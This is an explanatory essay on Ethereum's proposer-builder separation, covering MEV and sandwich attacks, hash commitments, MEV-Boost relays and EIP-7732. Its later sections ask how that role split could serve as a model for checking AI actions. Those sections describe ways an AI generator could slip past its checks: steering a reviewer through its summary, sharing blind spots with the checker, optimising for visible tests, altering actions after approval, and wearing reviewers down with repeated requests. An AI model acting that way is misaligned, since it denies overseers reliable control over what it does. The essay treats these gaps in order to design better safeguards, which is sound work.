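# Proposer-builder separation as a model for separating AI proposals from their verification

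## Blocks, commitments and the question about AI

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers maintain together without a central operator. They add new entries in batches called blocks. Under proposer-builder separation (PBS), a builder assembles a block's contents, and a proposer commits to those contents before seeing them, then puts the block forward to the network. Ethereum's researchers designed this split to stop one kind of profit from concentrating control of the network among a few large operators.

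People now let AI systems change code, make payments and reply to customers, and they want a check on those actions that the AI system cannot influence. PBS may be a useful model because it is a worked-out example of one party acting on another's work without seeing it first.

### How Ethereum adds a block

Anyone who deposits at least 32 ETH, Ethereum's currency, can run a validator, a program that helps decide what enters the ledger. As ethereum.org's page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* explains, the network can destroy some or all of this deposit, called the stake, if the validator cheats, for example by proposing two blocks when it should propose one. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, and 32 slots make an epoch.

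For each slot, the protocol pseudo-randomly picks one validator to be the proposer, with odds that depend on stake. Without any separation of roles, the proposer alone selects transactions from the mempool (the public pool of pending transactions), puts them in order, runs them to find out what they change, and broadcasts the signed result.

The other validators then check the block. According to *Block proposal*, another ethereum.org page, each one confirms that the block follows the correct parent and comes from the validator whose turn it was, and re-executes all its transactions on its own machine to see whether it gets the same result. The protocol draws a committee at random for each slot to vote on the block, and a validator that casts such a vote is called an attester. Every active validator attests once per epoch, so the same validators propose and attest at different times.

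Attesters check whether a block is valid. A payment from an empty account makes a block invalid, but a transaction order that hurts somebody doesn't. Most blockchains don't constrain the exact order of transactions within a block, and *Maximal Extractable Value* (2025), a study by the European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, identifies that freedom as the source of the problem described next.

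### Profit from ordering

Maximal extractable value, or MEV, is the profit that someone can make by choosing, ordering or leaving out transactions, over and above the standard block reward and the fees that users pay. The worry is older than Ethereum itself. Mancino and Sevim (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the subject, date it to August 2014, a year before the network launched, when a trader using the name pmcgoohan warned on Reddit that whoever makes the blocks could place trades immediately before and after a victim's. They define MEV formally as

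MEV(s₀, A) = max profit(s₀, σ), taken over all σ in Σ(A),

where s₀ is the state of the ledger, A the set of available transactions, and Σ(A) every possible ordering of every subset of A. For the formula to cover pmcgoohan's case, A has to include transactions that the block's maker could write and insert.

That case is now called a sandwich. *Conceptual Flaws of Decentralized Automated Market Making* (Park, 2022) calculates an example for a real trading pool that held about 38,100 ETH and 118 million USDC, a digital dollar. The pool set prices by keeping the product of its two holdings constant, so each purchase of ETH made the next one more expensive. A trader who buys 100 ETH would normally pay about $3,105 per ETH. If a speculator buys 100 ETH just before the trader does, the speculator pays $3,105 per ETH and the trader pays $3,121. The speculator then immediately sells at $3,121, making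 a profit of $1,639, which is exactly what the trader loses. Park's calculation leaves out trading fees, which matter at this size, but bots do make money this way. In March 2022, a bot sandwiched a 1.5 ETH trade, spending 4.14 ETH and getting back 4.46.

Room in a block is limited, so an attack also costs the fees of the transactions it pushes out. *Enshrined Proposer Builder Separation in the presence of Maximal Extractable Value* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a block has space for three transactions. Four are waiting, with fees of 30, 20, 15 and 5 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), and the one with the lowest fee is a trade from which an attacker could extract 50 gwei.

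| Block | Contents | Value to whoever makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | The three highest fees | 30 + 20 + 15 = 65 gwei |
| Attacking | The attacker's own transaction, its victim, the highest fee | 50 + 5 + 30 = 85 gwei |

The attacking block wins by 20 gwei. If the victim's trade had offered only 10 gwei, the attacking block's total would have been 45 and the honest block would have paid more. At 30 gwei, the two blocks would have paid the same. Both blocks are valid, and attesters would accept either.

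Some MEV comes from useful trading. For example, traders who buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive bring the two prices together. ESMA cites an estimate by Flashbots, a research and software group, that validators received 526,207 ETH, or about $1.1 billion, from MEV between September 2022 and early June 2024, although that figure also includes ordinary tips from users.

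### Why large validators gained, and the 2021 proposal

Small and large validators earn the same rate of return from ordinary staking rewards, but MEV favors larger pools of validators. *Proposer/block builder separation-friendly fee market designs* (2021), a research forum post by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, explains that a pool ten times bigger gets ten times as many chances to extract MEV. The larger pool can also spend far more on software that increases the profit from each chance, because it will use that software ten times as often.

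The advantage then compounds, because larger pools earn more and invest more. *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* on ethereum.org describes how this puts pressure on people who run a single validator at home to join these pools. Buterin pointed out that a pool made up of many independent members doesn't solve the problem, because one member still has to package the block and can secretly keep the MEV.

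This dispute is about more than income because validators also do the network's checking. If a few operators hold most of the stake, they can delay or block other people's transactions.

Buterin proposed taking the skilled part of the job away from validators. Specialist builders would compete to assemble the most profitable block. Each would offer the proposer a complete block, which the post calls a bundle, along with a payment, and the proposer would take the highest offer. Competition should force builders to hand over most of what they extract, so that a hobbyist's slot sells for roughly as much as a big pool's. The builder pays the proposer, though Ethereum.org's introductory page, *Proposer-builder separation*, mistakenly reverses this at one point. Building might still end up with a few specialists, but the plan allows this to keep validation widely spread.

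The post sets five goals for any such market:

- Proposers should not be able to take a builder's bundle, pull out the transactions and make their own bundle from them. Buterin calls this "bundle un-stealability".
- Proposers should need neither powerful computers and connections nor much technical sophistication.
- Builders should run little or no risk of a proposer cheating them, so that they have no reason to favour proposers with a reputation or a personal connection.
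- Proposers should run little or no risk from builders either, since otherwise new builders would struggle to enter the market. Any deposit that this requires should be as low as possible.
- The rules by which the network agrees on blocks should stay simple and safe.

The need to prevent theft shapes the rest of the design. Bots already watch the mempool for profitable transactions, copy them, and replace the original address with their own. A proposer that could read a builder's block could do the same without outbidding anyone, because it decides which transactions go into the block. Builders who feared this would sell only to proposers they trusted, which would be the big pools, because they have a reputation to lose. The market would then recreate the concentration among proposers that it was meant to reduce.

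So the proposer has to choose without looking. That happens to serve the hobbyist too, since comparing a few prices takes no expertise.

The plan allows the same party to be both proposer and builder. When a reader of the post asked whether proposers could run their own builders, Buterin said they could and that nothing was wrong with it: "The goal is simply that they should not have to be."

### Committing to something unseen

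If the proposer accepts a block it has not seen, the builder could swap the contents afterwards. Ethereum deals with this with a commitment, a published value that fixes hidden content so nobody can change it later. Rotem (2023), in *Topics in Cryptography (CS 355) Lecture #3*, compares a commitment to a locked opaque box. Alice puts a message inside, gives Bob the box, and later sends him the key.

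A good commitment is both hiding and binding. It is hiding if the person who receives it learns nothing about the content. Cryptographers make this precise with a game in which an adversary picks two messages, receives a commitment to one of them at random, and must say which. The scheme is hiding if no feasible method does noticeably better than a coin toss. A commitment is binding if the person who made it cannot feasibly find two different messages that both fit it.

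The usual tool is a hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint, or to recover an unknown input from its fingerprint except by guessing.

For example, a builder might have three transactions, a, b and c, that everyone can see in the mempool. It has chosen the order "abc" but keeps that order secret. It publishes the hash of "abc" under SHA-256, a standard hash function. The hash is a 64-character string that begins ba7816bf. This commitment is binding because, if the builder later claims that the order was "bac", anyone can hash "bac" and see that the result does not match.

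It is not hiding, though, because three transactions have only six possible orders, and a proposer can hash all six to see which one gives ba7816bf. *Not concealing* (1996), a Brown University course page, compares this to how attackers guess passwords, and adds that guessing can also work when the list of possibilities is long. If you suspect that somebody uses friends' birthdays as secret numbers, you can try those first.

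Random padding repairs the scheme. The builder draws a long random number r, publishes the hash of "abc" and r together, and keeps both secret until the reveal. The proposer can still list the six orders, but to test any of them it would also have to guess r. Rotem gives a bound under the idealised assumption that the hash behaves like a truly random function. With λ bits of padding, an adversary who makes q guesses wins the game above with a probability of at most ½ + q/(2^λ − q). For 256 bits of padding and 10²⁴ guesses, the advantage over a coin toss is below 10⁻⁵³.

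Silde (2025) states in *Commitments and Zero-Knowledge* that a hash hides a message only if the message looks random, unless random padding is added, which hides even a guessable message. A real block usually contains many transactions in an exact order, some of which never passed through the public mempool, so guessing the whole block is infeasible in practice. A one-word verdict such as "approve" would need the padding because it is easy to guess.

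In a commit-and-reveal procedure, a party first fixes content with a commitment and reveals it only afterwards. Anything sent openly with the commitment, such as the builder's bid, remains visible. A commitment to a worthless or invalid block looks just like a commitment to a good one, and the builder can still refuse to reveal the block. Ethereum therefore needs other mechanisms in addition to the hash. Trusted intermediaries called relays provide them today, and EIP-7732, a proposed protocol change, would build them into Ethereum's own rules.

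### The question about AI

For example, a company might use an AI system to maintain its billing software. The system writes a change and attaches a summary describing a corrected rounding error. A second AI model reviews the change. An engineer sees that the review was favourable and deploys the change.

In cases like this, the generator is the AI system that proposes an action or answer. The checker is the person, model or program that judges whether the proposal is acceptable. The authoriser is the person or program whose approval lets the action take effect. One party can hold two of these roles. For example, an engineer who reviews a change and also releases it is both checker and authoriser. If a company asks an AI system to grade the system's own work, that system is both generator and checker.

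A generator may influence how its work is judged, most obviously through its explanation. A reviewer who has read that a code change corrects a rounding error looks at the rounding, and may miss the line that removes a permission check.

Influence can also arise without any message between the generator and checker. If the company uses the same model for both, or two models with similar training, the gap in knowledge that produced a mistake may also prevent the checker from noticing it. This tendency to be wrong on the same cases is called correlated error.

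Training is a slower route. If developers reward the generator each time the checker passes its work, training reinforces whatever gets past that checker, including correct work and any kind of faulty work the checker regularly misses, even without any intention to deceive.

The question is whether dividing roles as Ethereum does, with some parties committing before they see certain information, can limit a generator's influence over the check on its own actions.

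An AI system that generates a proposal corresponds to Ethereum's builder, not its proposer, even though in ordinary speech the system "proposes" an action. On Ethereum, the builder composes a block, the proposer accepts it without writing any of its transactions, and attesters check the result. From here on, "proposer" always means the Ethereum validator.

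## How a builder and a proposer exchange a block unseen

A hash stops a builder from changing a block after offering it, but it doesn't ensure that the transactions are revealed once the proposer has signed, or that the proposer receives the payment the builder promised. Relays handle both today, and the network would handle them under EIP-7732.

### MEV-Boost, the system in use

Buterin's 2021 plan needed a change to Ethereum's rules. *builder-escrow-proposer separation*, a design note written before Ethereum moved to proof-of-stake in 2022, suggested a way to start separating the two roles without one. Lists of trusted proposers would not have scaled to thousands of validators, so the note put an escrow between builder and proposer. The escrow would hold the builder's block, show the proposer a summary, and publish the block once the proposer signed the summary.

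MEV-Boost is the software that put this idea into practice, and the escrows are now called relays. A validator that wants to use it registers in advance, giving the address where it wants its payment and a limit on how much computation its block may use. Flashbots' *MEV-Boost Block Proposal* describes what happens when that validator's turn comes:

1. The bid. A builder assembles a payload, which is the ordered list of transactions and what they change. It names its own address as the recipient of the block's fees and adds a final transaction that pays the proposer. It then sends the whole block to a relay.
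2. The header. The relay checks that the block is valid and that it pays what the builder says. It passes on only the header, a short summary that contains the block's hash but none of its transactions. MEV-Boost, which runs alongside the proposer's own software, collects headers from all the relays the proposer has chosen and picks the one that pays most.
3. The signature. The proposer puts this header where the transactions would normally go and signs the result, known as a blinded block.
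4. The release. MEV-Boost sends the blinded block back to the relay, which checks the signature and releases the full payload.

In the original last step, the relay returned the payload to the proposer, who then broadcast the complete block. In a newer version, the relay publishes the block itself, which saves bandwidth. According to Flashbots' *v1.10-alpha6* release notes, MEV-Boost falls back to the old method if a relay doesn't support the new one, because the proposer could otherwise miss its slot.

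The order of these steps protects the builder. The proposer can't read the transactions until it has signed a header that fits only the builder's block. To steal the profit, it would have to sign a second block for the same slot and lose some of its stake. *How to prevent MEV stealing by Proposer?*, a thread on Flashbots' forum, discusses this point. The penalty deters only thefts worth less than the lost stake, and in 2023 a proposer exploited a flaw in a relay to steal far more than that.

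### What each side trusts the relay to do

Flashbots' *Relay Fundamentals* describes relays as "doubly-trusted" because both the builder and the proposer depend on them. The builder sends the relay a block that the relay can read. The builder has to trust the relay to report the bid accurately, and not to take the block apart and keep the profit or leak the contents to someone who will.

The proposer signs for a block it has never seen. According to *Enshrined Proposer-Builder Separation*, an explainer on the planned change, the proposer trusts that a valid payload matching the hash exists, that the builder will pay the promised amount, and that nobody will tamper with the block. The payload also has to arrive in time. If the relay stops responding after the proposer signs, the proposer loses its slot, since signing a replacement could cost it part of its stake. It also loses the payment,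 because the payment is a transaction inside the missing payload.

A proposer can detect a bad relay more easily than a builder can. The proposer soon notices that its block never appeared, and the escrow note argued that validators' software could automatically drop any relay after a few such failures. If someone copies a builder's trade, the builder may not know who leaked it, and the note left builders to police such leaks themselves.

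Flashbots describes a further safeguard, a "circuit breaker" in a validator's software that makes the validator build its own blocks when the chain shows signs of trouble, such as a run of missing blocks. Flashbots has also suggested a monitor that would use public data to rate relays, which matters because anyone can run a relay.

Relays also have an incentive to check less. Builders send them a new version of a block every time they improve it, and checking each version means receiving all of its data. *Introduction to Optimistic V3 Relays*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, puts the traffic to a relay at 1.25 gigabytes per second at peak. Under its scheme, the relay would receive about one megabyte per second of headers, then a single payload of about one megabyte for the block the proposer chose. This is much cheaper and faster, but a relay can't test a block it doesn't yet have, so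 the proposer would sign before anyone but the builder had checked the contents.

### What the builder signs under EIP-7732

*EIP-7732* (D'Amato, Flaig and colleagues, 2024) is an Ethereum Improvement Proposal, the standard form for suggesting changes to the network. It sets out how to "enshrine" proposer-builder separation, or write it into the rules that every node follows. People usually call the result ePBS. The text has changed a good deal since 2024 and has now reached Last Call, the final stage of review.

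EIP-7732 splits each block in two. The proposer publishes a beacon block, which contains the validators' votes and other staking data. The builder publishes the payload separately, a few seconds later. Until now the beacon block has carried the full list of transactions, but *ePBS, distilled* explains that it would carry the builder's signed bid instead.

The most important parts of the bid are these:

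- The block hash, which is the commitment to the payload.
- The value, which is the amount the builder will pay the proposer.
- The requests root, a hash of the instructions that the payload's transactions send to the staking system, such as deposits and withdrawals. The next beacon block has to include exactly these instructions if it builds on the payload.
- The slot number and the parent block, which tie the bid to one place in the chain.

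The proposer can read the price but not the transactions, much as it can today. However, the network takes the payment from money the builder has already deposited, so the price is no longer part of the hidden payload.

A builder can register with a deposit of as little as 1 ETH. An earlier draft made builders become full validators with at least 32. Under the current text they sit in a separate register, cast no votes, and serve on no committees, so their deposits buy no influence over the checks on their blocks. (Nothing stops a company from running validators as well.)

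A builder can register with 1 ETH, but to bid, its balance must cover the bid plus the 1 ETH minimum and any payments it still owes. With no debts, a builder with 3 ETH can bid up to 2, and one that wants to bid 400 ETH for an exceptional block needs 401 on deposit. Every successful bid shrinks the balance, so builders must keep topping it up. They can't leave while they still owe a proposer money, and after asking to leave, they wait 64 epochs, nearly seven hours, to get their deposit back.

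Builders can broadcast their bids to the whole network. To limit traffic, nodes forward only the highest bid for each slot and parent block. A proposer can accept a broadcast bid, get one privately, or build its own payload. A separate field in the bid allows for payments that rely on trust, which the builder promises to send by other means. Relays could therefore keep operating, but proposers would no longer need them.

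### One slot and its three outcomes

The timetable for a 12-second slot looks like this:

| Share of the slot | Seconds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | The proposer publishes the beacon block with the winning bid |
| 25% | 3 | Deadline for attesters to vote on the beacon block |
| 50% | 6 | Deadline for the builder's payload to arrive |
| 75% | 9 | Deadline for the Payload Timeliness Committee to vote |

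The Payload Timeliness Committee (PTC) is a new group of 512 validators drawn at random from those attesting in the slot, with odds that depend on stake. Its members report whether they saw the payload by the 6-second mark and whether the bulk data that comes with it, known as blobs, was available. They check the builder's signature and that the payload has the right hash, but they don't run the transactions.

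In an invented example, a builder with 3 ETH on deposit expects to make 0.50 ETH from a payload and bids 0.40. Its rivals bid 0.38 and 0.25, so the proposer accepts the first builder's bid. Validators in this example have staked 32 million ETH in total. Each attests once every 32 slots, so those attesting in this slot have 1 million ETH staked between them.

The proposer publishes on time, and attesters holding 850,000 ETH vote for its beacon block within 3 seconds. By now the network has recorded a pending payment of 0.40 ETH from the builder to the proposer. The builder can watch the votes come in before it decides whether to reveal.

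Suppose the builder reveals the payload after 4 seconds. Of the 512 committee members, 480 report that it arrived on time, more than the 257 needed. The next proposer runs the transactions, finds them valid, and builds on the payload, which makes the slot full. The slot's own proposer gets 0.40 ETH, and the builder keeps the remaining 0.10 ETH as profit.

If the builder never reveals, the slot is empty, meaning the beacon block is on the chain but its payload isn't. The users' transactions have to wait for a later block. The network still makes the builder pay the proposer if attesters holding at least 60% of the slot's stake voted for the beacon block during the slot. Here the threshold is 600,000 ETH, and attesters holding 850,000 ETH voted for the block, so the proposer gets its 0.40 ETH and the builder gets nothing in return.

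With votes backed by only 550,000 ETH, the builder would have owed nothing, even if the beacon block had stayed on the chain. The threshold is meant to separate proposers who published on time from those who didn't.

A payload that arrives too late will normally leave the slot empty as well, and so will an invalid one. If an invalid payload arrives on time, the committee will have correctly voted that it was on time. Other nodes find the fault only when they run the transactions, and the next proposer then builds on the beacon block alone. *Enshrined Proposer-Builder Separation* describes how an attacker could abuse this by filling an invalid payload with arbitrary data and revealing it on time. Every node downloads the data, and its hash stays on the chain permanently. The attacker pays the bid but no transaction fees.

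The last outcome is a skipped slot. This happens if the proposer is offline, or if it publishes after 5 seconds, when attesters have already voted, and the next proposer ignores its block. No beacon block from this slot ends up on the chain, so the builder's pending payment disappears and the proposer earns nothing. A careful builder will have seen that the votes were missing and kept its payload secret, so nobody can copy its trades.

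A builder might also withhold a payload on purpose. It owes the 0.40 ETH whether it reveals the payload or not, so it does better to withhold it whenever the trades in it would now lose money, for instance because a price moved in the last few seconds. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which they call the free option problem, and the current text has no extra penalty for it.

### Three guarantees and how far they hold

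D'Amato and colleagues state the aims of the design as three guarantees.

- Unconditional payment: if the beacon block makes it onto the chain and the payload doesn't, the proposer still gets the money.
- Reveal safety: if the builder acts honestly and reveals on time, its payload ends up on the chain.
- Withhold safety: if the proposer holds back the beacon block and publishes it late, the builder doesn't have to pay, and it doesn't have to reveal anything either.

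The payment in the first of these depends on the 60% vote, though not on what the builder does, so "unconditional" is slightly too strong.

The guarantees conflict somewhat, because a proposer wants to be paid for any block it publishes, while a builder wants to pay only for blocks that are certain to stay on the chain. The 60% rule settles this by letting the attesters decide, so both sides depend on attesters being mostly honest. The hash doesn't rely on that assumption, because it binds the builder no matter how many validators the builder controls.

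D'Amato and colleagues therefore state limits on the guarantees. A group of proposers and attesters that controls several blocks in a row and more than 20% of all stake could remove a builder's payload from the chain and still make the builder pay for it. In the example above, that group would need more than 6.4 million ETH. The group still couldn't replace the payload with its own version in the same slot, because only the payload that the builder committed to is valid for that beacon block.

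Taking over the timeliness committee by luck is much harder. An attacker with 35% of all stake would hold about 179 of the 512 seats on average but needs 257 for a majority. The expected wait to draw a majority is 205,000 years.

That figure is for an attacker who tries to outvote everyone else. A builder who can also control which messages reach which validators needs only one dishonest committee member. If the honest votes are close to evenly divided, that member can tell half the network that the payload arrived and the other half that it didn't, so the two halves disagree about the chain. The proposal has no penalty for committee members who vote both ways. It discusses adding one, or raising the threshold to two thirds of the committee, but keeps the simpler rule because the attack also costs the builder money. The builder has revealed its payload and may not get it included.

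### Who checks what

Under EIP-7732, three parties check different things about a block. The proposer compares the prices that builders bid, the timeliness committee checks whether the payload arrived on time, and each node in the network runs the whole payload to check that the transactions are valid.

Today attesters have to validate the payload before they vote, within the first 4 seconds of the slot. EIP-7732 would move this validation to after the vote. The next proposer would have from the 6-second mark to the end of the slot to validate the payload, and everybody else would have 9 seconds, until 3 seconds into the next slot. During that time, a transaction can be in a revealed payload that a committee has voted for but most of the network hasn't validated. The transaction gets wider approval when the next proposer builds on the payload and the next set of attesters votes for the resulting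 block.

When attesters vote on an earlier block, they also state whether its payload is present, and they lose part of their reward if their answer doesn't match the chain.

None of these checks covers whether the order of the transactions hurts anyone. The attacking block from the earlier example passes all three. It is worth more than the honest one, so its builder can afford the higher bid and the proposer picks it. It also arrives on time and contains only valid transactions.

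Blinding protects the builder from a proposer who might steal its trades, but it doesn't protect users from the builder, which can read every transaction it uses, including those it exploits. If anything, blinding makes users slightly more vulnerable, because a proposer who would have refused to publish a sandwich attack can't see that the block contains one.

Ethereum's developers are separately working on inclusion lists to address one kind of abuse, builders leaving out transactions. An inclusion list contains transactions that other validators require the builder to include. EIP-7732 is compatible with such lists, and developers have provisionally put a version called FOCIL into Hegotá, the upgrade after next, though EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) notes that some object to it. Even when an inclusion list makes a builder include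 your trade, the builder can still put its own trade just before yours.

The proposer accepts the block without seeing its contents, but the nodes that test its validity see all of it, a difference that matters to anyone who wants to borrow this design for AI.

### The argument against building it in now

Not every Ethereum developer wanted this change yet. *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* argues against including it in Glamsterdam, the next big upgrade to Ethereum. It is an opinion piece by an engineer at Sigma Prime, which develops Lighthouse, one of the programs that validators run. The piece doesn't necessarily give the company's own view.

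The engineer mainly argues that EIP-7732 bundles two changes that Ethereum could adopt separately. One splits the beacon block from the payload, which gives validators more time. The other creates a market in which staked builders pay proposers without trusting anyone.

The time available for checking a block limits how big blocks can get. In the engineer's example, a difficult block takes one second to create and one second to spread through the network, which leaves 2 of the 4 seconds before the vote for checking it. If attesters could vote first and run the transactions afterwards, they would have 12 more seconds, and the next proposer would have 8. Ethereum could then handle much larger blocks without forcing people who stake at home to buy better machines. This would not require a new way of paying proposers.

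The engineer argues that MEV-Boost has worked well and that ePBS would not have prevented its few incidents. Researchers are still comparing other designs, so choosing one now would make it harder to adopt a better one later. The deposit would also make it harder for new builders to enter a business that a few firms already dominate. Even so, the engineer calls EIP-7732 possibly the best and most complete version available, and would support it if Ethereum had to adopt one soon.

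One of the proposal's co-authors had already answered several of these points in *The case for EIP-7732 in Fusaka*, written when supporters hoped to include the change in an earlier upgrade. It agrees that the extra time is the main benefit, and suggests reading PBS as "payload block separation". It argues that nearly all the complexity lies in splitting the block. After that, the market is a small addition that frees proposers from trusting relays, and a later upgrade can replace it.

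In response to the objection about the deposit, the co-author suggests that small builders could sell through a relay that has staked in its own name. The minimum deposit was later cut from 32 ETH to 1, which weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a builder still has to have the full amount of its bid on deposit before it earns anything from the block.

According to the same document, the average wait for an ordinary user's transaction to get into a block would rise from 6 seconds to 12, because the builder has to fix the contents of its payload before the slot's beacon block goes out, and it reveals them only later.

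The slot auction, one of the alternatives researchers have studied, would avoid that delay. It removes the block hash from the bid, so the builder buys the right to fill the slot and decides on the contents after the proposer has accepted. D'Amato and colleagues describe this as a simple change to their design. But *Enshrined Proposer-Builder Separation* reports that slot auctions have lost favour, because a proposer willing to take some risk could do better by making a private deal with a builder it trusts. Such deals would bring back the advantage of having the right connections, which Buterin's original plan was meant to remove.

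Developers considered separating the two parts in autumn 2025. According to New Week in Ethereum (2025), a newsletter that summarises their calls, at the start of October they wanted a written analysis of the trade-offs before deciding, and on 16 October they chose to keep the trustless payments despite the added complexity.

The opinion piece is persuasive on the narrower point that Ethereum could have had the extra time without the new market. Its claim that nothing about relays is urgent is harder to accept, because it rests on the relays' record so far, and in newer relay designs, proposers sign before the relay has checked the block.

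### Where the rollout stands

ePBS is one of two headline features of Glamsterdam, as Nixo (2025), in *Checkpoint #6*, reported. By May 2026 developers had a private test network on which different teams' software ran ePBS together with outside builders, according to Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik (2026), in *Protocol Cluster Updates*. In August the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that funds much of the work on the network, opened a test network to the public. Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the Platåberget Testnet* (2026) invited anyone to register there as a validator or a builder and try out the deposits.

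The upgrade then moved to Ethereum's two long-lived test networks, which developers use for final testing. It went live on Sepolia on 6 October 2026. It was due to reach Hoodi on 26 October, but the Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) show that developers called this off four days before.

The delay came from Glamsterdam's changes to what users pay for various operations, which are unrelated to builders and proposers. Testers had found programs already running on Ethereum that might stop working properly under the new prices. A security review found about 200 such issues. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reports that 24 of them require the owners to upgrade or move their programs. *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that none was critical.

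On 26 November, developers decided to go ahead with the upgrade unchanged. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) has scheduled it for Hoodi on 15 December. As of early December, no date is set for the main network, where proposers still get their blocks through MEV-Boost and its relays.

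## Which roles and trust assumptions carry over to an AI system

In an AI system, the generator corresponds to the builder because it writes the content. The authoriser corresponds to the proposer because its approval lets that content go forward. The checker corresponds to the attesters. Nobody appears to have suggested proposer-builder separation by name as a template for AI systems, so this comparison is original analysis.

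The two arrangements differ in when verification happens. In the billing example, the engineer reads the review before authorising deployment, so its verdict can inform the decision. An Ethereum proposer signs before the network has run the transactions, so it has only the offered price to go on.

Ethereum and an AI system also differ in who needs protection. Ethereum hides the block's contents from the proposer to keep the proposer from stealing the builder's work. An engineer gains nothing by stealing a bug fix from the company's own model, so the worry is instead that the generator will mislead whoever judges its work.

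| On Ethereum | What it must trust | In an AI system | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Today, that the relay won't leak or copy its trades. Under EIP-7732, that most attesters are honest. | Generator | Very little, since it has no secret trades to lose. |
| Proposer | Today, that the relay has a valid block and will release it. Under EIP-7732, that most attesters are honest. | Authoriser | That the action on the screen is the one that will run, and that the checker judged it well. |
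| Attesters | Their own software, and that most other validators are honest. | Checker | That its instructions describe the right goal, and that the generator hasn't shaped the evidence. |
| Users | That the builder won't exploit their trades. | People the action affects | That somebody is checking for the harm they would suffer. |

The relay's counterpart is the software that holds an action until it is approved and then runs it. EIP-7732 lets proposers do without relays because thousands of computers enforce the exchange between proposers and builders. A company's approval software normally runs on the company's own machines, so everyone still has to trust whoever administers it.

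### Related proposals

The nearest comparison from Ethereum is *Treating autonomous agents as untrusted participants*, a June 2026 post on its research forum. The post examines the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which became public by accident. Only a small part of the code calls the model, and most of the rest restricts what the model can do. The restrictions include a layer that refuses any change by default and checkpoints that hold sensitive actions for approval. The post calls these checkpoints a "commitment device" and argues that designers of blockchain markets solve the same problem, because they also can't make participants honest and have to limit what dishonesty can achieve.

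The post doesn't mention proposer-builder separation. A checkpoint that holds an action is a cryptographic commitment only if something also fixes the action's content. The post asks whether an agent's permissions could themselves be committed on a blockchain, and whether the whole comparison is a category error.

Buterin made a different proposal in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Many AIs would compete to answer a large set of questions, and people would judge only a small sample. The AIs whose answers best fit those judgements would win. Builders compete in a similar market, but they win by paying the most.

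Drexler proposed the open agency model, an earlier scheme unconnected with blockchains, as an alternative to relying on one all-purpose AI agent. In it, some models generate many plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen steps. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, makes the choice among plans "a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain them. These roles are close to the division between generator, checker and authoriser. Drexler notes that the scheme describes roles rather than systems, so one very capable model could in principle fill all of them. The company would then have nominally separate roles that could still share the same blind spots.

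### Rules and hashes

Ethereum's design depends on seven assumptions, most of which hold only partly for AI.

Proposer-builder separation assumes that validity is a fixed rule that anyone can check by running the transactions again. This assumption carries over to some of an AI system's work, such as whether a program compiles. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes a way to re-check parts of a language model's computation, which can expose an operator who skipped some of the work. This doesn't show that the answer is good, because a model can run correctly and still produce a bad one.

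Ethereum's attesters can give a clear answer only because they check something narrow, whether a block follows the protocol's rules, so a block containing a sandwich attack still counts as valid. No such rules determine whether a code change is wise or a refund is fair. Developers often use tests as a substitute. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on software written by AI agents, an agent optimises for the tests it can see. An agent that writes both the code and the tests may also misread the specification the same way in both, so the tests pass despite the error.

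The assumption that a hash fixes the content carries over best, because software can write down a payment or a database command exactly and hash it as it would a block. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a gateway that stores the proposed action, gets it approved, and runs only the stored copy. In four of the eight existing agent approval mechanisms where they could test for this protection, the action could still be changed after approval.

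On Ethereum, however, the bid specifies the parent block as well as the content, and the same transactions starting from the same state always give the same result. AI agents, by contrast, act on websites, files and company records that other people keep changing. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) covers research on actions that were sound when an agent planned them but out of date when it carried them out. In one study, a combination of three defences reduced the rate of such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

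A commitment can cover more than the action. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) propose tying together the agent, the exact request, the context in which it will run, and proof that it satisfies the relevant policy. An approval could then not be used in other circumstances. Someone still has to decide which circumstances to include, because a commitment can't cover all of them.

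### Deposits, owners and numbers

Ethereum makes some misconduct expensive by putting validators' stakes and builders' deposits at risk. This deterrent doesn't carry over to an AI generator, which has no money to lose. Its owner may lose customers or face a lawsuit, but the generator can still make another proposal.

Limits on requests can partly replace a deposit. Kodathala and colleagues found no limit on approval requests per run in any of the seven agent systems where they could measure it. Their own gateway allows one pending request per session and locks out an agent after three refusals. This stops an agent from wearing down a reviewer with repeated requests, but it does little to stop a single bad request that looks reasonable.

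The deposit also backs the builder's bid. An AI generator has no deposit behind its claims, so if it states that it is 95% sure a change is safe and the change turns out to be harmful, nobody can collect anything. Penalties also work best on parties that know they are misbehaving. According to the June 2026 post, the usual arguments from incentives weaken if many agents are "confidently wrong rather than strategically adversarial".

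Proposer-builder separation also assumes that the parties have separate owners and interests. Most proposers buy their blocks from outside builders, and each side has its own money at stake. A company that deploys AI, however, often controls both the generator and the checker, and may use the same model for both. Experiments have found that models tend to favour their own output.

*VReAct* (2026), a design for verifying the work of AI agents, requires less separation. The verdict has to come from a different component than the one that produced the work, and the controlling software has to enforce it so the generator can't ignore it. The preferred verifier is a separate model, but an ordinary program or a fresh call to the same model with restricted input is also acceptable. This is a sensible minimum, though a fresh call could still repeat the model's mistakes. Separate ownership doesn't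 rule out shared mistakes either, because two companies may train similar models on similar data.

Ethereum also relies on many randomly chosen checkers to keep attackers from controlling a committee. If a company runs 512 copies of a checking model, a faulty action that gets past one copy will probably get past most of the others, and choosing among them at random doesn't help. Using different models helps only to the extent that they miss different faults.

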